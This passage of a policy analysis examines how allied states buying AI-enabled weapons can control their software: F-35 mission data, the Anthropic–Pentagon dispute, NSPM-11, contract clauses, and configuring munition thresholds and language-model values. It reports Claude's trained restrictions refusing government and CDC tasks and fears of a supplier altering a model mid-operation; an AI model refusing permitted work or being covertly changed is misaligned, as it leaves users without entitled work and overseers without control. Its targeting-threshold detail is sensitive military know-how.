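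Several allies write their own data, but they do it in the United States. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where they can reprogram the data quickly for "sovereign missions", according to Janes. Norway and Italy share another. The US Air Force's *F-35 PSC* lists 90 posts for the first laboratory, 60 of them filled by British and Australian personnel, and 50 for the second, 15 of them filled by Italians and Norwegians. It lists a team of 40 Americans to do the work for all other customers.

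A country's access has depended on its status in the F-35 programme. SLDinfo's *Software Upgradeability and the F-35 Global Enterprise* (2019) described laboratories sorted by level of capability or access, with a separate one in California for countries that had bought the jet through government-to-government sales. A country can also gain skill over time. Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* reports that Italy eventually completed a mission data file on its own.

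Writing the data does not require the source code. Even the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan lack full access to that code, according to Hunt's *Access denied* (2025). The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) quotes an American rule that US citizens must perform certain functions to protect critical technology, and adds that the rule limits other countries' ability to test or modify the jet independently. A British officer can therefore change how the aircraft recognises a radar, but cannot freely change the program that uses the result.

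The Pentagon denied rumours that Washington had a switch to turn off F-35s remotely, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. The denial may be correct, but it offers buyers little reassurance because nearly all F-35s depend on support from the US government and its contractors. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes one of its editors on how to hobble an exported weapon: "you just stop providing support for it and it will wither away". Advanced systems deteriorate fastest. Old mission data would be an early problem for a jet whose enemy keeps changing its radars.

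The Aviationist calls Israel the only country permitted to operate a fully independent system for its F-35s. Gizmodo reports that Israel's contract lets it run its own software without the programme's logistics network and do its own maintenance. So the restrictions on other buyers are American policy, and a buyer with enough influence can negotiate them away, though few have Israel's influence in Washington. Israel still depends on the United States for the jets and their parts, so its independence is mainly in software and daily upkeep.

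The F-35 is an imperfect guide to weapons that rely on machine learning. Its threat data sits in a separate file, which an ally can rewrite while the code stays secret. The munition's ability to recognize a military truck is spread through the weights of a trained model. To stop it from mistaking a cattle lorry for a military truck, somebody has to retrain the model or add a separate check. An offer of "F-35-style access" could therefore let B change the settings around the model but not correct the model itself.

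### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's terms of use limit the customer by contract. Its training choices limit what the software will do when asked, and its updates can change both limits. The US government fought with one of its own suppliers over all three in 2026.

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth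 ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts, within 180 days according to ASIS International. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave separate reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance. He wrote that such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve them. He objected to surveillance because the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.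 Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, which the court order quotes. He argued that the terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", and that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He warned that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, leaving the department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said that the "approval role" referred to a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. In a public post, Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto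 power" over military operations.

The two sides disagreed less about what the Pentagon planned to do than about who may rule out particular uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon has the better argument on command, since soldiers cannot consult a company during a battle, but Anthropic is more persuasive on reliability, because a lawful use can still be more than the model can do safely. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by ASIS International, suggests that Anthropic would have been far more comfortable if Congress had legislated on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

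On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since ruled differently under different statutes. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, so the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

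The courts also emphasised different facts about control, and a foreign buyer needs to know both sets. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask. A deployed model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement first. The appeals court looked at how Anthropic builds its models. It noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

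Both findings can be true. If B runs a delivered copy on its own computers, the supplier cannot switch it off, but it still decides how the next version will behave. This can cause problems even when the supplier means no harm. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. A small foreign ministry with the same complaint might wait longer for a fix.

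The dispute could also affect allies through American contractors. In March the Pentagon told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, and extended the prohibition to defence industry contracts. A contractor that sells the same decision-support product to both the Pentagon and B may prefer to replace the model for all its customers. B would then receive a model that tends to propose different targets, because of an American dispute in which it had no part.

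### "Any lawful use" when the user is an ally

In a contract between an American company and the American government, "lawful" refers to the law that binds the United States. If the supplier copies the word into its contract with B, "lawful" could mean lawful under A's law, B's law, or both.

Suppose the contract defines lawful use by country A's law. It would then permit B's officers to strike an oil truck that funds an armed group, even though B's own law forbids the strike. That does no harm by itself, because the contract doesn't order the strike. B is worse off where A's law is stricter. If A is the United States and B is Britain, the American position may be stricter on doubt about civilian status, so a British strike could satisfy British law and still breach a contract that measures lawfulness by the American manual. A contract that required compliance with both countries' laws would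 hold B to the stricter rule on every question.

Someone must also decide whether a use was lawful. If the contract doesn't specify who, the supplier may suspend support on its own lawyers' advice and leave B to sue in A's courts. B should want its own government to decide during an operation, with any dispute about money settled afterwards.

Anthropic's two limits would also not serve B as they serve Americans. The surveillance limit protects people in the United States, and Amodei's statement expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. B's citizens are foreigners to the United States, so if B wanted the same protection for them, it would have to ask for it explicitly. The limit on lethal autonomous warfare could also restrict B. If B's munition contained a model sold on those terms, B might breach the contract by using the munition exactly as its own legal reviewers had approved.

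"Any lawful use" only stops the supplier from forbidding things. It doesn't oblige the supplier to build a system that can follow B's law.

### What Washington demands from its own suppliers

On 5 June 2026, while the Anthropic cases were in court, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which also ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, to disable or degrade it, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the exception for approved acts covers all of these or only modification. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's official summary, applies prior approval to all of them.

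Agencies are to achieve this "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause alone cannot achieve it, because a company that promises not to disable a system may still be able to disable it. The technical arrangement that the California court described comes closer, because the customer holds a static copy, tests each replacement and decides when to install it.

Agencies must enforce the policy, as far as the law allows, by terminating contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with it. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy to become contract requirements and reads the termination order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

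The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable" and "controllable". Controllability means that someone can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Read naturally, this requires more than adjustable settings. A user who raises the munition's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 changes when it attacks, but not how its model tells a lorry from a military truck.

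The definition doesn't specify who steers the system or who chooses the objectives. A system could meet it even if only the company's engineers could retrain the model. The American government can tolerate this gap because it can insist on approving the engineers' work and can cancel their contract. If B buys the same product, the system is just as steerable, but the people who can steer it answer to A's government and the supplier's management.

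These protections do not cover foreign buyers. NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, and it mentions allies only in connection with sharing analysis of threats from foreign AI. If American and allied forces used the same version, a change that B requested might need Washington's approval. The United States refuses to depend on a company that could alter its software, but it expects allies to fly the F-35, whose code they cannot fully see and whose support Washington could withdraw.

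A buyer can still use the memorandum's wording. The memorandum names companies and adversaries, but an allied government is neither, so B's version should also cover A's government. However, A is unlikely to give up all its influence over a weapon that it licensed.

### Four ways to buy

The cheapest choice is to take the munition as delivered and restrict its use through orders. B gets it quickly and at the price other customers pay. If B wants it only for an emptied front line, that may be enough. The problem comes later, when B's needs change but the supplier keeps to its own timetable. Samuel White, who teaches military law at UNSW Canberra, makes a related point about AUKUS, the defence technology partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If Australia comes to rely on allied technology, intelligence and logistics, it may find it hard in practice to refuse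 a future operation, even though it would still be legally free to do so.

B can instead negotiate for access and for a right to approve updates. It has the most influence before it signs, especially if it negotiates together with other buyers, as Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom did for their laboratory. That arrangement keeps sixty British and Australian specialists in Florida who could otherwise work at home, and a small air force may not have ten to send. To use a right to approve updates, B also needs engineers who can judge an update within days. Without them, B will either approve updates unchecked or delay them all, including fixes for security flaws.

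A third route is to put national software on a foreign airframe. In July 2025, Airbus and the American company Kratos announced a plan to offer the German Air Force the Valkyrie, an uncrewed combat jet, with an Airbus mission system, ready for combat by 2029. Kratos would supply an aircraft that already flies, sparing Germany years of airframe development, and engineers in Europe would write the mission software. If that software includes target recognition and the rules for proposing an attack, German lawyers could discuss a target category with the engineers who define it.

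This division of labour gives a buyer the greatest control where its law matters most. It also means paying two companies and making their products work together, and each company can blame the other when something fails. The airframe would remain an American export, so Washington could still refuse to supply spare parts or approve a resale. The boundary between the two systems also needs care. If the aircraft's flight software determines what happens when the radio link fails, having national mission software does not give the buyer control over that response.

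Anduril and the German company Rheinmetall announced a partnership in June 2025 to build European versions of Fury and other systems, but assembling a system in Europe does not by itself make its software European. For a buyer's lawyers, who trains the model that classifies threats, and who may change it, matters more than where the factory is.

Building everything at home gives B the most control but usually takes the most time and money. American export controls can still apply to a foreign product that contains an American component, so a single sensor might mean that B needs Washington's consent to export the system later. A domestic supplier may also be no better than a foreign one at meeting legal requirements. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) point out that industry has no duty to make its products comply with IHL. If a ministry doesn't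 explain early what its law requires, it may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system it cannot lawfully use. Sari and Evans also found that the section on legal and ethical considerations in the main British guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

For most buyers, the second route is the sensible choice for weapons with narrow uses, such as attacking hostile radars. National software is worth its extra cost when a weapon has to tell military lorries from civilian ones, because the buyer's law and local conditions affect nearly every decision in that task.

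### Why sellers refuse

The most obvious reason is secrecy, because an enemy that learned the munition's thresholds, or which features its model relies on, could disguise its trucks accordingly. The company also worries that competitors could obtain the model's weights, which took years and a great deal of money to train but fit on a portable drive.

A also has to consider who else might get the software from B, whether or not B intends to share it. B's ministry may use foreign contractors or have weak computer security. Copying a model, unlike stealing a missile, leaves the original in place, so A might not learn of the leak for years.

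A's last reason is that B may misuse the weapon. Once A has handed over the code and every means of control, it can do little if B starts launching munitions over inhabited villages. Many people who would object to a foreign off switch in B's air defences would want A to have one in that case. A supplier has a narrower version of the same concern, because it doesn't want to be blamed for a strike by a model that B retrained.

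These are good reasons to withhold weights and source code, but weaker reasons to withhold a list of target categories or advance notice of an update. B's cleared staff could read both on the supplier's premises. If B misuses the weapons, A can stop future deliveries and support without keeping a hidden way to disable weapons that B's soldiers' lives depend on. Stopping deliveries and support gives A less influence, and its effect is more gradual, but B can plan for it.

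### Terms to settle before signing

B's negotiators can turn all this into a short list of clauses. The table pairs each with the likely trouble if it is missing.

| Term | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| "Lawful use" means lawful under B's law, as B's government interprets it | The supplier or a court in A decides whether B's strike breached the contract |
| B runs the system on its own equipment, and nobody outside B can disable it | The system stops during an operation because of a dispute elsewhere |
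| The supplier announces every change, and B may test it first and keep the old version | The threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.80, and B finds out after a strike |
| B's own staff may change target data and agreed settings | B waits for a foreign laboratory while the enemy fields new equipment |
| B's reviewers and testers receive agreed evidence for each version | B has to trust the supplier or forbid uses that may be lawful |
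| The terms also bind the makers of models and parts inside the product | A model maker's limits restrict B, which never agreed to them |
| B keeps the system's records and controls any reuse of its data | B cannot reconstruct a bad strike, and its operations may train other customers' systems |
| The supplier supports each version for a fixed period and pays for harm from changes it concealed | B loses support early, or compensates victims with no way to recover the money |

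Some of these clauses conflict. If B keeps an old version for three years, the supplier has to maintain software that its other customers no longer use, and will charge for it. An old version may also stop exchanging data properly with allies' newer ones. B could limit the right to changes that affect targeting and accept security fixes automatically, provided the supplier can deliver the two separately.

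The larger weakness is that A's government has not signed the contract. A supplier cannot provide code, engineers or updates that A later refuses to license, and most contracts excuse a company from delivering what its government forbids. B therefore needs A to approve the access terms, either in the export licence or in an agreement between the two governments, before B pays anything.

The same problem affects escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. Releasing the code to B is an export. If B applies for permission only after support has ended, it may be asking the government that ended the support. The export licence should therefore cover the release from the start, and B should hold the encrypted copy in its own territory.

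## Setting the buyer's rules in the system

State B's contract lets B's staff change agreed settings, but those settings can only do what the software supports. Configurable value specification means building a system so that its user can set the legal and ethical limits it works under without rebuilding it. B's lawyers and engineers must turn each difference between B's law and A's, and each condition from the Article 36 review, into something the munition can check in flight.

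### Which rules can become settings

A rule can become a setting if the software already measures whatever the rule depends on. The munition tracks its position, its flight time and the state of its radio link, and its model gives every object a category and a score. B can therefore limit the search area, rule out a category or raise the threshold by entering a few values. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that such constraints specify what must not happen, so a system that satisfies them is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. But this certainty covers only the software's own data. If the enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position, it can dive outside its permitted area while its computer records that it stayed inside.

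Other rules depend on a difference that the model has not learned. If the model confuses cattle lorries with military trucks, B has to collect images of both, label them under its own guide and have somebody retrain the model. But more photographs would not help a model tell an armed group's fighters from its cook, because they differ in what they do over weeks. The model would also need intelligence about their roles, in a form it could process.

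Proportionality is hard to encode with either method. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* lists proportionality and distinction among the principles that are fundamentally difficult to turn into constraints. The military advantage of a strike depends on the commander's plan, which may change after launch. B can set a cruder rule, such as no attack if the camera detects anyone within 50 metres of the target. The munition can easily check this, but the rule forbids some proportionate attacks and does not protect people indoors.

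| Rule | How B can change it | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search area and flight time | Setting | A correct position and clock |
| Target categories | Setting, for categories the model already has | Correct labels |
| Confidence threshold | Setting | Scores that match real error rates |
| Human approval | Setting | A working link and a person with time to look |
| Behaviour on lost contact | Setting | A safe place to go |
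| Military truck or cattle lorry | Retraining | New labelled images |
| Fighter or cook | Retraining, if the data show the difference | Intelligence on each person's role |
| Proportionality | Neither; a person decides | The expected harm and advantage of this attack |

### Three layers of permission

Three sets of limits apply to every attack. The supplier builds in fixed limits, B's lawyers add limits that follow from B's law, and a commander adds the rules of engagement (ROE) for the mission. The munition may attack only if all three allow it.

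Suppose the fixed limits allow attacks on fuel trucks and the ROE allow attacks on any enemy vehicle east of the river, but B's lawyers have ruled out fuel trucks. The munition must then not attack fuel trucks. Adding a rule can shrink the set of targets that all the rules allow but never enlarge it, so a commander in a hurry cannot restore a target that the lawyers removed.

Arkin's ethical governor already worked by removing options. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, explains that the governor replaces a forbidden attack with a "null response", which means doing nothing, and notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. B should also want the governor's warning to the operator, because without it a crew watching a munition circle cannot tell a legal block from a fault.

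The software also needs a default for cases that no rule covers. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes a rule set for a language model that runs a security checkpoint. One rule bars operators' instructions from overriding the ROE. Another makes defensive monitoring the default when a person's intent is ambiguous. The equivalent default for the munition is to hold fire unless a rule explicitly allows the attack.

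The legal layer contains only the parts of B's law that B's staff could write as settings. Proportionality is not among them, so an attack can pass all three layers and still be unlawful. The operator's screen should therefore show "not blocked" rather than "lawful".

Settings also act only on the model's output, so every setting treats two objects alike if the model gives them the same category and score. If a tanker that supplies an armed group's pickups and one that takes oil to market both score 0.97 for "fuel truck", B cannot separate them by adjusting settings. It would need other information, such as intelligence on which depot the group's vehicles use.

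### B's configuration, line by line

B settles on a profile that turns off the war-sustaining category, raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, requires human approval in towns, and makes the system abort if it loses contact.

Switching off the war-sustaining category, which in this munition covers fuel trucks, stops attacks on trucks whose cargo merely earns the enemy money, but also spares those that fuel the enemy's own vehicles. The result also depends on how the supplier built the switch. Suppose the model scores a truck 0.60 for "fuel truck", 0.38 for "military truck" and 0.02 for "civilian lorry". If the switch deletes the category and the software rescales the other scores to add up to 1, "military truck" rises to 0.38/0.40, or 0.95. The munition then attacks, even though the model scored "fuel truck" highest and B had forbidden attacks on fuel trucks. The software should keep recognising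 the category and block attacks on anything in it.

With the **threshold at 0.95**, the detector does not flag the lorry beside the farm building, which scored 0.84, but it also misses many real targets. The table assumes that the detector flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones at 0.80, and 70% and 0.4% at 0.95. It gives the results for 10,000 vehicles on the emptied front line, where 60% are military, and in the town, where 5% are.

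| | Front line, 0.80 | Front line, 0.95 | Town, 0.80 | Town, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles missed | 300 | 1,800 | 25 | 150 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 80 | 16 | 190 | 38 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 98.6% | 99.6% | 71.4% | 90.2% |

On the front line, the higher threshold spares 64 more civilian vehicles but lets 1,500 more military ones go. In the town, it spares 152 more civilian vehicles and lets 125 more military ones go. B's commanders may accept the trade-off in the town but resent it on the front line, so B might want a separate threshold for each area.

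The system still falls short of a 95% standard in the town because its scores are not true probabilities there. On the company's test images, half of which show military vehicles, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is military. In the town, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 19 to 1, so a lorry that scores exactly 0.95 is as likely to be civilian as military. To require a real probability of 95%, B would have to set the threshold at about 0.997.

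Doctors face the same difficulty with language models that advise patients whether to go to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the same trade-off between missed emergencies and needless referrals could require a different threshold for each model. The paper suggests choosing the threshold from a modest sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. B could do this with images from its own border, as long as it repeats the process when the traffic changes.

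**Human approval in towns.** B's reviewers ruled out using a munition that attacks by itself in the town, so human approval there is a condition of any wider approval. A person may notice a school bus or recall a report that the munition never received. The rule doesn't cover the farm building, which is outside any town. The software also needs a map of what counts as a town, and a map from last year may omit a camp for displaced families.

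Approval also takes time. If one operator supervises ten munitions and each sends an image every two minutes, the operator receives five images a minute and has 12 seconds to review each one. B has to specify that an unanswered request counts as a refusal, and limit how many munitions one person supervises.

**Abort on lost contact.** Under this rule, the munition cannot attack once B can no longer call it off. The rule changes little in towns, where attacks need human approval that nobody can give without a link. It matters mostly on the front line, where B expects jamming and the reviewers were content to let the munition attack without human approval. With the rule on, an enemy with a jammer can stop every munition B launches there. B might reasonably drop the rule for tanks on the emptied front line and keep it for lorries.

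"Abort" also needs a definition. The munition could circle until the link returns, fly to a chosen point or dive into open ground. It must eventually come down with its warhead, and a field that is empty in March may be full of people at harvest. If the link fails two seconds before impact, pulling up may only cause the munition to explode somewhere else.

### Giving a language model B's priorities

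B's headquarters also uses a language model to draft target proposals. B can put its rules into written instructions, have somebody retrain the model on B's own examples, or specify the attributes of the decision-maker it wants the model to imitate.

American forces already have a retrained model, Defense Llama. According to Drinkall, Scale AI adapted it from Meta's Llama 3, and it drafts courses of action and analyses adversaries. B could commission a similar model trained on its own manual and past legal advice. B would need access to the model's weights or a willing supplier, and its reviewers would have to assess each new version afresh. Retraining also spreads B's priorities through the whole model, where lawyers can't read them. B could instead use written instructions, which lawyers can read and B can change in an afternoon, but models follow them unevenly.

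Simple instructions work best. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put 1,440 questions to ten models, each setting one value against another, such as security against personal freedom. In one test, they told two of the models to act as a person who put one value above all others, and repeated this for each of ten values. The chosen value came first in all 20 cases. When they asked all ten models to argue for one side or the other, the answers shifted in the expected order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

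A state's law involves several values, and results are weaker when instructions rank several values than when they make one supreme. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents a target order for five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. When the order was in a written prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values were in the correct position, compared with an average of one for a random order. This was a hard test because the researchers had chosen orders far from each model's usual one. The average rose to 3.7 when they put the order in a "skill", a package of instructions inside the software that runs the agent, and counted only the best such software for each model.

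Models differ in how closely they follow numerical instructions. Yamin and colleagues told 18 configurations of six models how bad a missed emergency was relative to a needless referral, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and inferred from the models' decisions which ratio each had applied. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. Some models with little or no reasoning hardly adjusted at all. If B instructs its model that a wrong strike is nineteen times as bad as a correct one is good, the ratio the model applies may depend on which model the supplier installed.

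The wording around an instruction also matters. When Zhang and colleagues added that delay would cause systemic failure and demanded an immediate choice, all ten models gave security more weight. Military staffs write similar prompts in a crisis, so a profile that B tested with calm questions may shift then. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested prompts that steered models towards government power or individual rights in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B responded strongly in all three languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more in some than in others. A translation of B's instructions therefore needs its own test.

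Instructions also shift some values more easily in one direction than the other. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that models respond to instructions to value most rights more, but resist instructions to value them less. Security often starts so high that instructions can mainly lower it. The resistance may reassure people who worry about misuse, but it means that B cannot rely on instructions to set each value at the level it wants.

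None of these experiments involved choosing targets, and other language models scored many of the answers. The experiments show how far B can rely on instructions in general, but they don't measure how often B's own model would propose an unlawful strike.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has done the most sustained military work on decision-maker attributes. DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment, a programme for difficult decisions where people disagree about the right answer, such as whom to treat first after an attack. The programme manager, Turek (2024), says it aims to produce a numerical score for how closely an algorithm matches trusted people, which would help others decide when to delegate to the algorithm. DARPA (2023) chose Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to develop the algorithms and CACI to run the evaluation. Experts in law and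 ethics advise the programme.

In an early study of this method, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and utilitarianism (doing the most good for a group). Each scenario offered choices that matched a high or low level of an attribute, and the prompt defined the attribute and asked for one level. Without steering, Llama 2 13B picked the matching choice about half the time. The prompt raised this to 79.6% for high levels and 76.1% for low ones. The researchers then sampled five answers under the "high" prompt and five under the "low" one, and counted each answer to the prompt for the unwanted level as a vote against that choice. That raised the figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. Falcon 7B gained little or nothing, and one attribute had only three scenarios.

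*ALIGN* (2025) lets users choose the attribute from a menu. In its example, a thief is more seriously injured than another patient. The unsteered model treats the thief first because of the injuries, but a user can select a different priority. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for the wounded, so a menu that offers "the more deserving patient first" gives soldiers an option they may not lawfully choose. B's legal layer would have to remove that option before any user saw the menu.

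The programme's evaluation, reported by McVay, de Visser and colleagues in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, raises the same problem. The researchers measured how 64 military medical staff weighed four considerations, including a patient's moral responsibility for the situation and a patient's ties to the participant's own unit. Participants then saw decisions from systems that matched their priorities to different degrees. When they had to choose between a system steered towards their own priorities and an unsteered one, they delegated to the steered one 85% of the time. They also trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only 0.23, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. A medic who favours comrades may trust a system that does the same, even though neither would be following the convention.

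Kitware's design is more useful to B than the trust scores. Ordinary training pushes a model towards the average preferences of many people. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes "steerable pluralistic" models, which can adopt whichever profile of values the user specifies. Allies could then share one model, with a separate profile for each state. In this design, a language model scores every option on each attribute, and a fixed formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile.

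Putting the profile in the prompt worked less well, and got worse as profiles included more attributes. On a dataset about the quality of answers, where guessing would be right half the time, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the right option 68.4% of the time with the formula and 57.2% with the prompt. On moral questions, the figures were 58.9% and 54.8%. These results are far too low for targeting, though newer models may do better. Still, keeping the profile separate from the model suits a buyer with its own law, because B could change the profile without changing the model, rerun old cases from stored scores and show a court which number decided the outcome.

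DARPA has since moved on to cybersecurity. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the agency wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the goal of this phase, which began in April 2025, as "human-off-the-loop" delegation. Before adopting that goal for targeting, B would need evidence that the delegated decisions were lawful as well as acceptable to the people delegating them.

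### Who may loosen a limit

The menu that lets B turn off the war-sustaining category also lets another buyer turn it on. The legal argument for such menus is that each state is responsible for its own attacks under its own treaties, so a supplier that sets one answer for all customers will get it wrong for some. Yamin and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine, where a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may sensibly accept different numbers of unnecessary referrals.

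One objection to these menus is that people use them under pressure. A commander who is losing a battle can lower the threshold to 0.50, and civilians in the area have no say. Adams and colleagues warn that malevolent users could steer models by the same methods. Sellers may also use the menu to avoid blame. If the munition kills three farm workers, the supplier and A's government can both point out that B chose the settings.

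That excuse is weaker than it sounds, because the supplier still chose the labels, the defaults and the range of settings. Defaults alone can do great harm. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only about 48% of emergencies in one published test. When Yamin and colleagues told the model it reportedly used that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. The service's users had never chosen the original trade-off. A supplier that lets customers set 0.50 has also decided that 0.50 is acceptable for a weapon.

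Fixed minimum limits, which no customer can remove, suit rules that every customer's law contains and that the software can apply reliably, such as a block on targeting the coordinates of working hospitals. These limits also prevent some lawful attacks. An ambulance used to move missiles can lose its legal protection, usually after a warning, but a fixed block on attacking ambulances would still protect it. Fixed limits also give the supplier power over the customer's operations, so the list should be short. The supplier of a language model may try to enforce them by training the model to refuse requests that break them. However, Li and colleagues found that how often a model refused military prompts was a poor indicator of how lawful its answers were when it did respond.

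B can also lock settings itself, so that only its defence ministry can change them. A lock keeps the munition within the terms of the legal review and stops a commander who is tempted to lower the threshold. But changing a locked setting is slow. If enemy tanks occupy a village that the ministry has excluded, the battery may wait hours for a new profile.

Two-key changes, which a commander and a legal adviser must both approve, are faster. Arkin's governor similarly required two people to alter rules based on the law of war. The second key offers little protection if the legal adviser is a captain whose next promotion depends on the commander. If A's government or the supplier holds the second key instead, B has given a foreign party a veto over its operations.

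For the munition, B should combine a few fixed limits, a locked profile, and a requirement for two keys to loosen any setting during an operation. One person should be able to tighten a setting alone. In an air-defence battery, however, B should require two keys to tighten a setting as well, because a higher threshold can let a missile through.

B can deal with the seller's excuse by dividing responsibility in writing before launch. S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for this. Each state would decide the exact contents, but the directive would set out the missions a commander authorises and the risks the commander accepts. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. The supplier would then be responsible for designing a switch that rescales scores, and B's commander would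 be responsible for turning it.

### How settings fail

The simplest failure is launching a munition that still has its factory defaults. Suppose B's battery runs short of munitions during a battle, unpacks a new crate and launches at 0.80 with human approval off. B can prevent this by requiring that the munition not launch until someone loads a profile digitally signed by B's ministry.

An update can undo a profile's restrictions even if its settings stay the same. Suppose B's profile switches off "fuel truck", and a new version splits that category into "fuel truck" and "tanker trailer". "Fuel truck" stays off, but "tanker trailer" is on by default. B can avoid this with a profile that lists what the munition may attack instead of what it may not, because new categories then stay off until B adds them. An update can also change what a threshold of 0.95 means, since the new model may score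 the same truck differently.

Changing the software around a language model can change how the model scores on values. Dong and colleagues kept the model the same and swapped only the program that runs it as an agent. In 74% of 93 comparisons, the score for a value varied by more than one point across these programs. By comparison, average differences between whole families of models ranged from 0.33 to 1.25 points. The same program raised one model's score and lowered another's, so the effects did not follow a pattern that B could correct for. B therefore has to repeat its checks after any update, even if the supplier truthfully reports that the model is unchanged.

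Rules can also conflict. The checkpoint rule set requires the system to identify unknown vehicles before escalating, and to keep its distance until it has verified their identity. If a robot's camera cannot read a number plate from that distance, the robot cannot follow both rules and make progress. The rule set ranks identification as "critical" and distance as only "high", so a system that followed the ranking would drive up to a possible car bomb. B's staff should look for such conflicts in a desk exercise that runs the whole profile against awkward cases. In B's own profile, for example, a munition that aborts by flying to a safe point may have to leave its permitted search area to get there.

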